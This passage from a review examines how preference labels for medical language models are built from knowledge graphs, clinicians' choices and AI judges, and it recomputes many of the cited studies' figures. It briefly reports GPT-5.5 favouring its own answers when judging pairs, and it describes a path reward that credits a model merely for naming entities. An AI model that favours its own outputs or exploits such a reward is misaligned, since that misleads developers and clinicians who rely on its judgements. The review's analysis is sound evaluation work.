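| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

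The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, but the second and third had some of the lowest. Across all twelve models, the listed rates give a rank correlation of about zero between preference and harmlessness failures, not the −0.64 printed beside the paper's scatter plot. The paper's conclusion contrasts the most preferred model's 18.0% failure rate with 7.2% for a "more conservative" model, without mentioning that clinicians ranked that model second. The results support the claim that preference rank is a poor predictor of safety, but not the claim that clinicians favour dangerous models.

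Even the weaker claim is uncertain, because the models answered different questions. GPT-4o, for example, had to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), a task GPT-OSS was never given. Nearly 90% of answers to the electrocardiogram questions failed on harmlessness or accuracy.

The individual choices are better evidence. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who chose between two answers also scored both. The table below, derived from the paper's figures, shows how the chosen answer's score compared with the rejected one's.

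| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time when the harmlessness scores differed, and the more accurate answer 97% of the time when the accuracy scores differed. These results are much more reassuring than the paper's title, although a clinician who likes an answer may score it higher on everything.

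Elhassan and colleagues emphasise instead that in 46.0% of choices the preferred answer had no advantage on harmlessness. A clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds, so most of these choices aren't mistakes. But on these pairs, DPO would be learning from something other than a difference in harmlessness.

To find out what else influenced the choices, the researchers tried to predict them from three groups of features. They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help predict the choices and approaches 1 as predictions improve.

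| Features | Pseudo-R² |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer, or referring the patient onwards | 0.0002 |
| All of them together | 0.731 |

The paper converts the first three figures into shares of 48.3%, 51.6% and 0.1%, and concludes that surface features slightly outweigh safety. But the first two groups overlap heavily, since together they predict far less than the sum of their separate figures. The paper also counts completeness as a surface feature, which is odd in medicine because an incomplete answer may omit a warning the patient needed.

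Clinicians tended to choose the longer answer, and longer answers failed on harmlessness more often (49.7% against 22.6% for shorter answers). Both rates are higher than any model's rate in the main results, so they probably come from a different set of ratings, and the direction of the difference is more believable than its size. The preferred answers in MedArena were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for which models had written the answers and for formatting such as bold text, length no longer had a significant effect. Clinicians may be choosing longer answers for their detail and layout rather than their length.

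Caution explained almost none of the clinicians' choices. Refusals and referrals appeared in only a few per cent of answers, and a rule-based program identified them. Clinicians may neither reward nor penalise caution, but there were too few cautious answers to show how they would treat a model that was cautious more often.

Elhassan and colleagues also reversed each choice where the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness. When they ranked the models again, the order changed. Developers who have both choices and scores could make the same correction before DPO, and would need to reverse at most about 6% of pairs.

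### When the graph and the clinician choose differently

Preferences drawn from a graph may be worse than clinicians' choices or safer when the two differ, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which. Suppose a patient on warfarin asks about back pain. A clinician might pick the longer, better organised answer without noticing that it recommends ibuprofen, while labels based on a graph that records the interaction would correctly mark that answer as rejected. But a clinician who preferred an adjusted dose of vancomycin for a patient with kidney disease would be right, and PrimeKG's contraindication would be too strict.

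When two answers are equally sound and differ only in tone, neither choice is safer, and a developer should drop the pair.

The MOOVE results make it hard to justify large differences between a graph's preferences and clinicians' on grounds of safety. Clinicians chose the answer they considered more harmful in only 4% of comparisons, so if a graph's preferences differed from theirs on 30% of pairs, most of those differences would probably be errors or arbitrary choices. However, the 4% excludes dangers that clinicians failed to notice. To count those, developers could show a second group of clinicians the disputed pairs with the graph's evidence and ask which answer is more likely to cause harm.

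Safety can also suffer when training concentrates on one part of preference. Beikzadeh and colleagues trained one model with DPO on empathy alone and another on both empathy and safety. GPT-5, again playing patients, compared each with six other models. The empathy-only model won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety, while the model trained on both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. Training only on a graph's facts could similarly neglect urgency or tone, although this experiment didn't test that.

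### Turning clinicians' choices into principles

ClinAlign stretches clinicians' time in a different way, by turning their individual choices into general rules:

1. GPT-5.1 picked out 7,034 medical questions from 103,575 public ones that already had competing answers.
2. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question, and the majority decided. Their choices matched those of the original users only 60% to 64% of the time.
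3. GPT-5.1 drafted scoring criteria based on each choice. One physician revised them and another checked the result, repeating the process until they agreed.
4. The researchers and physicians sorted the criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, then condensed them into 119 principles.
5. For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the situation and turns the matching principles, about 23 on average, into criteria for that question.

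Under one principle, when a serious problem needs an examination or a test, the answer should state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk next step. A graph of facts could not express a rule like this.

The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about 5.4 minutes of physicians' time and $2.16 per question. If the total includes the three initial choices as well as the two reviews, each task took little more than a minute. MedArena's clinicians spent an average of 2.5 minutes choosing between two answers, so some of the checking here may not have been thorough.

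Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO, not DPO, and used another language model to score answers against the criteria. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physicians' revisions | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
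| Principles, same questions | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, the principles did at least as well as criteria that physicians had revised one question at a time, and the researchers could use them to add thousands of questions without new physician labels. Training on the larger set raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 15.0 to 33.4, above OpenAI's 2025 model o3 (31.6) and slightly below the specialised medical model Baichuan-M2 (34.7).

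Physicians' revisions added only 1.7 points on HealthBench Hard and lowered the safety score. The drafts they revised already reflected physicians' choices, and no comparison model was trained on criteria from ordinary users' choices, so it is unclear how much the physicians contributed overall. HealthBench also uses a language model to score answers against written criteria, which closely resembles the training.

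Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not consistently improve multi-step reasoning. They also had models revise their answers using the principles, without any training, but the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

The principles don't include a database of medical facts. For medication safety, one of ClinAlign's task types, a principle can require an answer to consider drug interactions but can't list them. A developer could use the principles to decide what an answer should cover and a verified knowledge graph to check its facts. Lyu and colleagues didn't try this, and clinicians would still have to choose between answers that pass both checks.

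## Testing whether the graph's choices match clinicians'

A developer could test a graph-derived pair directly by showing a clinician both answers, hiding which one the graph preferred, and asking which is better. None of the studies below did exactly this. The closest compared a graph's score with clinicians' judgements of single answers, which gives only indirect evidence of how well the score ranks two answers to the same question.

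### Agreement with 200 safety labels

Abdullah and colleagues report the best figures. Clinicians marked 200 answers as safe or unsafe, and the graph scorer classed an answer as safe if its score was above 0.85. The clinicians' and scorer's labels agreed with a kappa of 0.91. The calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the share of answers that clinicians called safe, was 0.038.

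This kappa is surprisingly high, given that the same paper's physicians reached only 0.84 with each other when they looked for physiologically impossible statements in a separate task.

The researchers chose the 0.85 cut-off using the same 200 labels, and a cut-off fitted to one set of labels will usually do slightly worse on new ones. The loss is probably small, because they had 200 labels and only one number to choose, but they could have checked this with a fresh set of labels.

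The paper's own breakdown of the 200 answers raises a larger doubt. It sorts them by score into ten equal groups:

| Group | Average score | Share that clinicians called safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest scores) | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 31.0% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 63.5% |
| 6 | 0.74 | 74.0% |
| 7 | 0.81 | 83.5% |
| 8 | 0.87 | 90.0% |
| 9 | 0.92 | 95.5% |
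| 10 (highest scores) | 0.97 | 98.0% |

A cut-off of 0.85 falls between groups 7 and 8. If the top three groups pass, about 28% of all answers are safe and pass, and about 37% are unsafe and fail. The scorer and the clinicians would then agree on only 66% of answers, with a kappa of about 0.37. Of the possible cut-offs between groups, the best is a score of about 0.6, which would raise agreement to 80% and kappa to 0.58.

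The average gap between the two columns is 0.064, not 0.038, although a different grouping could explain the difference. The percentages are also odd, because each group should contain 20 answers and 8.5% of 20 is 1.7. Until other researchers can check the labels, the kappa of 0.91 is best treated as unconfirmed.

The table's results are more encouraging for the order of the scores, which is all a preference pair uses. The share of safe answers rises in every group. Based on the table's figures, a randomly chosen safe answer would outscore a randomly chosen unsafe one about 87% of the time. This probably overstates how well the scorer would do on training pairs, because the two answers in a pair respond to the same question and tend to be more alike.

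The labels also can't test every pair. If a program drew two of these answers at random, both would be safe or both unsafe about 52% of the time, and the labels would give no reason to prefer either. Such pairs become more common as the model improves, so the labels can test a smaller share of pairs in later rounds of training.

### A score for factual claims

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, compared a graph-based score called FAITH with clinicians' judgements. FAITH evaluates answers and does not train a model. It works in four steps:

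1. GPT-4o extracts the medical claims from an answer, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis".
2. A program links both entities in each claim to UMLS, and leaves out the claim if it can't match them.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two entities in the graph.
4. It scores the claim from the path, then averages the scores of all the claims.

The score for a claim is *S*/*D*. *S* is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. *D* is the sum of the penalties for each step on the path. A step's penalty is larger if its relation rarely occurs alongside the claim's relation, or if the step goes through an entity with very many links.

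Suppose the relations match perfectly and each step has a base penalty of 1. A direct link then scores 1, and a path through one obscure entity scores 0.5. If that entity instead has a PageRank (a measure of how well connected it is) of 0.01, the score falls to 0.27.

FAITH's scores correlated considerably better with the clinicians' judgements than conventional measures such as overlap with a reference answer did. But part of the correlation may come from some questions being harder than others, and that part wouldn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

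FAITH leaves out claims it can't match to UMLS, which is sensible for a fact-checker but risky for ranking, because a claim about an invented drug doesn't lower the answer's score. Zhou and colleagues introduced the similarity measure partly to tell "indication" from "contraindication", but it may not do so reliably, because representations of text often place opposites close together.

The extraction step can also affect the result. *MedScore* (2025) found that the same answers received very different factuality scores depending on how a program split them into claims, although it checked those claims against text and the knowledge of language models instead of a graph. Developers who validate a graph scorer should therefore settle on an extractor first, and repeat the validation if they change it.

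### Judging paths to a diagnosis

A different approach is to train a language model to judge the graph's paths. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a hospital note and ten UMLS paths and asked which path led to the patient's diagnosis.

The labels came indirectly from physicians, who had listed the diagnoses for each note. A program then started from the medical concepts in the note and followed every path of up to two steps. It labelled a path as right if it ended at a listed diagnosis and as wrong otherwise, and no clinician judged whether the paths made sense. This produced 27,535 training examples from 326 notes.

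For example, one path in the paper goes from "Elevated k" to "Chronic kidney disease (smq)", a grouping of related terms, and then to "K excess". Both ends mean too much potassium, and they are connected only because they belong to the same group. The program still counts this as a correct diagnostic path. It would also count a sensible path to a plausible diagnosis as wrong if the physician hadn't listed that diagnosis.

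The table gives the results for choosing one path from ten. The scores are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct path on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.3 | 4.8 | 27.0 |
| SFT | 52.9 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 15.9 | 29.4 | 18.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 85.0 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
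| SFT with explanations | 59.5 | 73.7 | 84.3 |
| SFT with explanations, then GRPO | 59.7 | 77.2 | 84.4 |

DPO made Qwen2.5 worse than before any training, although it helped Qwen3. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, since the right and wrong paths for a note can share many words, but Khatwani and colleagues didn't measure it. GRPO after ordinary SFT worked very well on one model and hardly at all on the other two. SFT on an easier version of the task, with only two paths to choose from, raised all three models' scores to between 38 and 53. Training them to write explanations as well as choose a path helped all three more, with scores of about 60 to 84. Another language model, o3-mini, wrote the explanations used in training, so AI feedback contributed a good deal to this improvement.

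Skill at choosing paths mostly failed to transfer to other tasks. The Qwen2.5 model that scored 85.0 on paths had a ROUGE-L score of only 13.0 when writing a patient's diagnoses from the note, compared with 21.1 for the untrained model. Of the path-trained models, only Qwen3 clearly beat its untrained version on this task. It had started at 5.7, and direct training on diagnoses raised its score further.

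The results on multiple-choice exam questions were better. The best path-trained versions of Qwen3 and Gemma each improved by more than 12 percentage points, to 57.0% and 43.4%. Direct training on exam questions took both models to 50.6%, so path training did better for Qwen3 but worse for Gemma. Qwen2.5 gained 1.2 points, or three questions out of 251.

The paper's discussion also credits GRPO with improving Qwen2.5's written summaries. But in the results table, the model with that improvement, from 2.68 to 2.79 on average, is a merger of two SFT models that had no GRPO training.

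Word overlap is a crude measure because a model that answers "Hyperkalemia" gets no credit when the graph's term is "K excess", although a clinician would accept either. Some of the failures may therefore be differences in wording. Even so, a model that picks the right path may not be able to judge an answer written in ordinary prose.

### Language models as judges

The main alternative to a graph is a language model that reads both answers and picks one. It can assess qualities that a graph leaves out, such as tone, and needs no entity linking. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of such judges.

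The questions came from physicians who used OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. In the main dataset, 149 practising physicians made 1,156 comparisons between answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty and judged the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

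Feng and colleagues compared the judges with the specialists by ranking the four systems by each judge's choices and calculating Kendall's tau. This is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Four systems make six pairs for each criterion, or 30 across the five criteria.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs of systems in the specialists' order |
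| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |
| Panel of all three models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |

(The last column follows from the averages.)

GPT-5.5 did badly largely because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The specialists had ranked those answers last on all five criteria. The panel did not fix the problem, and both other models did better alone than the panel did.

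These figures may understate how well the models would label pairs. Tau compares rankings of whole systems, and it counts the reversal of a near-tie as heavily as any other reversal. On accuracy, the specialists barely separated Claude from Gemini, whose wins minus losses were −1.5% and −2.1% of comparisons. A judge's choices could match the specialists' on most individual answers and still reverse those two. The models' choice of best system generally matched the specialists'. The models also used minimal reasoning and were not tuned for the task, so a more careful set-up might do better.

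The specialists' ranking has its own weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although it had no part in the statistical analysis. Fewer than 2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted responded.

Favouritism is still a serious problem when a language model judges an answer written by a model from the same family. Graph-based scoring avoids this problem, but it can favour answers that happen to use the graph's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH with older measures, including two based on language models, but not with a strong model asked to choose the better answer, so it is unclear whether a graph or a language model would do better on factual pairs.

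### A study that would answer the question

The design used by Feng and colleagues needs only a few changes to test a graph's labels:

1. Draw a random sample of pairs from those that the model will train on, with separate samples for indications, contraindications and other relation types. Use only one pair per triple.
2. Fix the graph, the extractor and any cut-offs before clinicians see the pairs.
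3. Hide the graph's label and the source of each answer, and put the two answers in random order.
4. Have at least two clinicians from the right specialty judge each pair independently.
5. Ask which answer they would rather give the patient, then ask separately which is more likely to cause harm.
6. Allow "neither" for both questions. On the first, clinicians should also record whether both answers are good or both are bad.
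7. Test some simple alternatives on the same pairs, such as a language model judge and a rule that always picks the longer answer.

Pairs built from the same triple share its errors, so 300 pairs from 30 triples could provide little more information than 30 independent pairs.

If the graph matches the clinicians' majority on 85% of 300 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 89%. Because the order of the answers is random, chance agreement should be about 50%, so kappa is about (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Developers should compare this agreement with the agreement between two clinicians on the same pairs.

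The results should give agreement both with and without the pairs on which clinicians answer "neither", because DPO would train on those pairs as if one answer were better. If clinicians choose "neither" on 60 of the 300 pairs and agree with the graph's preference on 85% of the other 240, they have endorsed that preference on only 204 of the 300, or 68%.

As in the audit of the graph itself, a pooled sample gives almost no information about rare relation types. A type that makes up 2% of the pairs contributes only about six to a simple random sample of 300. Even if the graph got all six right, its true accuracy on that type could still be as low as 54%.

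Taking 100 pairs from each of three types solves most of this problem. The agreement rates below are invented.

| Relation type | Share of training pairs | Pairs tested | Agreement | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indications | 60% | 100 | 92% | ±5 points |
| Contraindications | 38% | 100 | 80% | ±8 points |
| Off-label uses | 2% | 100 | 55% | ±10 points |

Weighted by their share of the training pairs, these rates give an overall agreement of 87%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The unweighted average, 76%, would understate agreement. The weighted estimate is nearly as precise as one from a simple random sample of the same size, and the separate rates also show that the graph's labels for off-label uses are little better than guesses.

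The safety question needs more pairs than the preference question, because serious errors should be rare. If clinicians review 300 randomly sampled pairs and find none where the graph chose the more dangerous answer, the true rate could still be about 1%, or about 100 dangerous labels in a set of 10,000 pairs.

The test would take little clinician time. The physicians OpenEvidence recruited took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five criteria. At that speed, two clinicians could each judge 300 pairs in about 21 hours between them, plus a little more time for a third to settle disagreements.

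### Spending a small budget on uncertain cases

Once developers know roughly how reliable the graph is, they can use the remaining clinician time to correct labels. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a useful example in *MentalHospital*, although they didn't use a knowledge graph. They trained five small evaluators to score simulated psychiatric consultations on qualities such as empathy and diagnostic rigour.

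Five large language models gave each piece of a consultation a score from 1 to 5, with reasons. If enough of them agreed on a score, their assessments became SFT examples. If not, a clinician read the five assessments and picked the best. Every assessment with the same score as the clinician's pick became a chosen answer for DPO, and the others became rejected answers. If the five scores were 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 and the clinician picked a 4, that decision could produce up to six pairs.

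The results below are averages for the five evaluators, compared with experts' scores on new cases. Weighted kappa penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Training | Weighted kappa | Exact matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.759 | 36% |
| SFT on cases where the models agreed | 0.879 | 64% |
| DPO on cases that clinicians decided | 0.944 | 79% |

Clinicians' decisions clearly seem to have helped, but the test was easy because Yang and colleagues kept only the samples on which three experts gave the same score. It therefore doesn't measure how well the evaluators handle disputed cases, which are the ones clinicians spent their time on during the evaluators' training. The researchers also didn't try giving clinicians the same number of random cases, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing uncertain ones.

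They also argue that general language models are unreliable judges, citing a weighted kappa of 0.677 and 22.5% exact matches. These are the same figures they give for their untrained 8-billion-parameter model on empathy, so the finding may not apply to larger models.

A developer could send clinicians the graph-derived pairs on which the graph and a language model judge disagree. Pairs with a narrow score gap, an uncertain entity match or a claim missing from the graph are also good candidates.

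Suppose the graph and the judge disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 pairs, and the graph is wrong on 40% of those and 5% of the rest. A clinician would find about 31 wrong labels in 300 random pairs and about 120 in 300 disputed pairs.

Reviewing only disputed pairs would be a mistake, though, because the graph and the judge can make the same error. In this example they share 425 wrong labels, none of which a review of disputed pairs would find. Reviewing 240 disputed pairs and a random 60 of the undisputed pairs would still find about 99 errors, and would give some warning if shared errors were common. Developers should keep all of these pairs separate from the validation sample, since agreement on cases chosen for their difficulty will be lower than agreement overall.

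A graph also lets clinicians correct more than one pair at a time. If a clinician rejects a label because the edge behind it is false, and 40 pairs rely on that edge, the developer can withdraw or reverse all 40. So when two cases look equally uncertain, the clinician should start with the one whose edge supports more pairs.

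## How models trained on graph signals perform

Published results for models trained on graph signals are mostly encouraging, but nearly all come from methods other than DPO. The comparisons also tend to change several things at once, so it is often hard to tell how much the graph contributed.

### Graph labels and human preferences

Abdullah and colleagues make the closest comparison with human labels. They trained Mistral-7B, a general model, with five rounds of ORPO on answers ranked by their graph scorer. They also trained separate versions on 5,000 human preferences, one with ORPO and one with DPO.

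Five board-certified physicians then rated 100 answers from each of six systems, without knowing which system wrote each answer. Three physicians checked each answer for physiologically impossible statements, which the paper calls hallucinations. The table also gives the share of answers that passed the rule checker and the accuracy on medical exam questions.

| Training | Hallucinations, rated by physicians | Passed the rule checker | Exam accuracy |
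| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 23.7% | 54.6% | 61.2% |
| DPO on human preferences | Not rated | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| ORPO on human preferences | 14.1% | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| SFT that included the training scenarios | 11.4% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| ORPO on graph labels, round 1 | Not rated | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| ORPO on graph labels, round 5 | 5.1% | 86.4% | 75.2% |

The physicians' ratings are the best evidence here, but 100 answers is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals are 2.2% to 11.3% for the 5.1% figure and 8.6% to 22.3% for the 14.1% figure, so they overlap. The 9-point difference is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 1 point to 17.

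Some of the paper's other hallucination figures are hard to interpret. It reports critical hallucination rates of 3.7% for ORPO on human preferences and 0.4% for the graph-trained model, but 0.4% of 100 answers is less than one answer. It also states that physicians rated only six systems, yet its appendix lists hallucination rates for dozens of variants and for every training round, including 10.4% for round 1. The paper does not explain who or what produced these extra figures, so they can't be treated as physicians' ratings.

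The amount of training differed too. Five rounds supplied 8,750 graph-labelled pairs, with new answers in every round, while the human preferences were a fixed set of 5,000. Round 1 is a fairer comparison because it used only 1,750 pairs. After it, 74.8% of answers passed the rule checker, compared with 65.2% for ORPO on human preferences. This 9.6-point lead is less than half the 21.2-point lead after round 5.

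Even round 1 had an advantage in subject matter, because its pairs came from the same kinds of invented scenario as the test. The paper does not specify what questions the human preferences covered or whether clinicians gave them. SFT with the training scenarios, which used no preference labels, reached 67.3% on the rule checker, slightly more than ORPO on human preferences. Some of the graph-trained model's lead therefore probably comes from training on similar cases.

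Abdullah and colleagues call the rule checker independent, but it and the training graph both use DrugBank, which makes this comparison uneven. Training with ORPO on graph labels pushes a model towards DrugBank's facts, while training with ORPO on human preferences does so only if the labellers happened to agree with those facts. Only the physicians' ratings clearly avoid this problem.

The model may have learned more than the graph's individual facts. It scored 76.1% on exam questions when the graph contained the relation needed for the answer and 72.8% when it did not. The difference would probably be much larger if the model had only memorised relations from the graph.

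The model also performed fairly well when the researchers made the test scenarios messier by reordering sections, removing some laboratory results and other details, and replacing clear names with ambiguous abbreviations. The graph scorer rated 84.2% of the model's answers safe, down 6.6 percentage points. The share for the model trained on human preferences fell by 6.9 points from a much lower starting level.

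All 2,500 scenarios are synthetic. Real notes are longer and contain text copied forward from earlier visits, and the tests reproduced neither feature. Abdullah and colleagues say testing on real clinical data is the most important next step.

### Graph scores and AI feedback

Yan and colleagues compared RLKGF with AI feedback from GPT-4o-mini on seven models with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, using PPO for both.

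RLKGF's reported average gains in accuracy were 5.67 percentage points on GMD, 10.73 on DXY, 8.38 on MZ and 1.21 on MED-D. The last figure seems to be a mistake, because the results for the seven models on MED-D give an average gain of 2.12 points. RLKGF was more accurate for every model on every dataset, which is more persuasive than any of the averages.

A few extreme results account for much of the average gain. On DXY, half of the total gain came from one model, Qwen1.5-4B. AI feedback lowered that model's accuracy from 40.0% to 31.4%, while RLKGF raised it to 68.9%. On MZ, half of the total gain came from the smallest model, which scored 32.4% with RLKGF and 2.8% with AI feedback.

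GPT-4o-mini was also not always the best labeller. The researchers repeated the AI feedback training for five of the models on the three public datasets, using Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 as labellers. With labels from Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen1.5-4B reached 62.5% on DXY, which closed most of its gap.

RLKGF still wins 14 of the 15 comparisons when it is measured against the best of the three AI labellers in each case. But its average lead is 3.6 points on GMD, 5.2 on DXY and 5.1 on MZ, and a stronger current labeller might well close that gap.

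RLKGF also had an unusually suitable graph, which covered all the diseases and symptoms in each dataset. When Yan and colleagues switched to the existing Chinese graph, which lacks nearly half of the links between these diseases and symptoms, diagnostic accuracy on DXY was 52.4%. Their 3-billion-parameter model had reached 65.4% on the same dataset with AI feedback. A developer with only an incomplete graph may therefore do better with a language model as the labeller.

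The study has no clinicians' preferences, but it does have the diagnoses that doctors recorded. The researchers used these for SFT, which gives a rough idea of how graph scores compare with labels from clinicians. These are averages for the seven models:

| Dataset | SFT on recorded diagnoses | PPO on graph scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GMD | 67% | 53% |
| DXY | 53% | 50% |
| MZ | 42% | 50% |
| MED-D | 40% | 25% |

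Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did clearly better on the two larger datasets, GMD and MED-D. Yan and colleagues conclude that SFT is still the most effective way to give a model new knowledge, especially when data is plentiful.

Training on graph scores may generalise better than SFT to patients from a different dataset. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.3% on DXY before training. After training on GMD, it scored 61.2% on DXY with RLKGF but only 36.8% with SFT. However, these results come from only one model and one pair of datasets.

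### How much of the graph reaches the model

A program can also diagnose directly from the graph by picking the disease with the highest score. On MED-D, this method chose the right disease 80.5% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on those scores.

The table shows the same comparison for all four datasets. The last column gives the model's improvement as a share of the improvement needed to match the graph.

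| Dataset | Possible diseases | Model before training | Model after RLKGF | Graph score alone | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MZ | 4 | 37.9% | 62.7% | 68.5% | 81% |
| DXY | 5 | 45.3% | 73.1% | 82.5% | 75% |
| GMD | 12 | 63.6% | 71.1% | 79.1% | 49% |
| MED-D | 20 | 35.5% | 38.0% | 80.5% | 5% |

The model gained less of the graph's accuracy as the number of possible diseases increased. On MED-D it gained almost none, even though the graph's top choice was correct four times out of five.

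One likely reason is that the model learns only from a score for each disease it names. From thousands of these scores, it would have to work out how MED-D's 351 symptoms relate to 20 diseases. MED-D's questions also list about 18 symptoms each, compared with about 5 in the other datasets.

PPO also scores only the answers the model gives. If a patient has tuberculosis but the model always answers pneumonia or bronchitis, it never receives the high score for tuberculosis. It can learn that bronchitis is a worse answer than pneumonia without learning that tuberculosis is the right one. The problem gets worse as the list of diseases grows.

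On-policy DPO would have the same difficulty, but prewritten pairs could supply the missing disease. DPO might also handle the close scores on long lists better. Yan and colleagues tested only PPO, so there is no direct evidence for either possibility.

Model size is also part of the explanation. The same 3-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% on MED-D after SFT on the recorded diagnoses, so it could learn more than it did from the graph scores, but it was still far below 80.5%.

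Putting the patient's part of the graph into the prompt worked better than RLKGF on this dataset. Adding the relevant triples raised the untrained model's score from 35.5% to 46.7% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.5% to 66.4%. The two approaches can also be combined. On GMD, adding triples to the prompts of the RLKGF-trained models raised their average accuracy from 53% to 61%. For a long list of diseases, a developer should probably give the model access to the graph when it answers instead of relying on training alone.

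### Longer chains of reasoning

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tested whether graph rewards help a model combine facts. They took paths from a UMLS-based graph and used a language model to turn each one into a four-option multiple-choice question. The training questions used paths of one to three triples, while the 3,675 test questions used two to five.

The main model has 14 billion parameters. It was trained on 19,660 questions with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then on another 5,000 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The comparison model was trained on the same 24,660 questions with SFT.

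| Test questions | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Hardest of five difficulty levels | 48.9% | 56.8% |

The gain from GRPO was 7.5% on paths of four triples and 11.1% on paths of five, although neither model had trained on paths of those lengths. On five-triple questions, the trained model scored 89.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much larger models from late 2025. However, the training and test questions came from the same graph and question-writing process, so the smaller model had trained on similar questions.

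The GRPO reward gave the model up to 1.5 points for mentioning the entities on the path in its reasoning, added 0.1 for a correct final answer and subtracted 1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer that mentioned every entity on the path would therefore score 0.5, while a correct answer that mentioned none would score 0.1. The path reward depended only on whether the entities' names appeared, so the model would get the same credit for writing "treats" as for writing "is contraindicated in".

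To find out how much the path reward contributed, Kansal and Jha trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different combinations:

| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| SFT only | 70.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the answer reward | 79.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the path reward | 79.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO with both | 82.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO with both, but no penalty for wrong answers | 68.0% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with an ordinary answer key, which added 8.7 points to the SFT model's accuracy. The path reward added another 2.7. With 3,675 test questions, that second gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. But removing the penalty for wrong answers lowered accuracy below the SFT model's, so small changes to the reward can have large effects. The 2.7-point gain would be more convincing if it appeared in several repeated training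 runs.

The path reward alone did nearly as well as the answer key, which looks promising for questions that have no key. However, every question here came with a path that would usually include the correct answer or point closely to it. A real patient's question has no such path, so a program would have to find one.

The path reward also seems to depend on earlier SFT. When Kansal and Jha applied GRPO directly to the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered accuracy with 5,000, 10,000 and 24,660 training questions. With 10,000 questions, accuracy was 64.2%, slightly below the untrained model's 65.0%.

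Memorised paths don't explain the results. Only 1% of the test questions shared a chain of three triples with a training question, and the model did slightly worse on those (78.4%) than on questions that shared no triples (82.0%). False edges are a more serious concern, because they appear in both the training and test questions.

The score is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. In one published example, a 17-year-old girl with a bone cancer may need drugs to build muscle. The model correctly chooses the option about the risk of birth defects, but its explanation describes her as "not yet of childbearing age". The answer still counts as correct, and the path reward would not detect the mistake because the explanation contains the right entities.

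Khatwani and colleagues found that skill at choosing graph paths mostly did not transfer to other diagnostic tasks. Kansal and Jha attribute this to training that did not build from simple facts to longer chains, and say that their method overcomes the problem. Their test doesn't show whether it does, because it contains only multiple-choice questions from the same graph and no hospital notes.

### Diagnosis from hospital records

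Zeng and colleagues tested Lung-R1 on real records, including 300 anonymised lung cases, and the model had to write a diagnosis from each one. An automatic score from 0 to 5 measured how well the diagnosis matched the reference. Lung specialists rated answers on the same scale, and their ratings agreed well with the automatic scores (weighted kappa of 0.83 for both sizes of Lung-R1).

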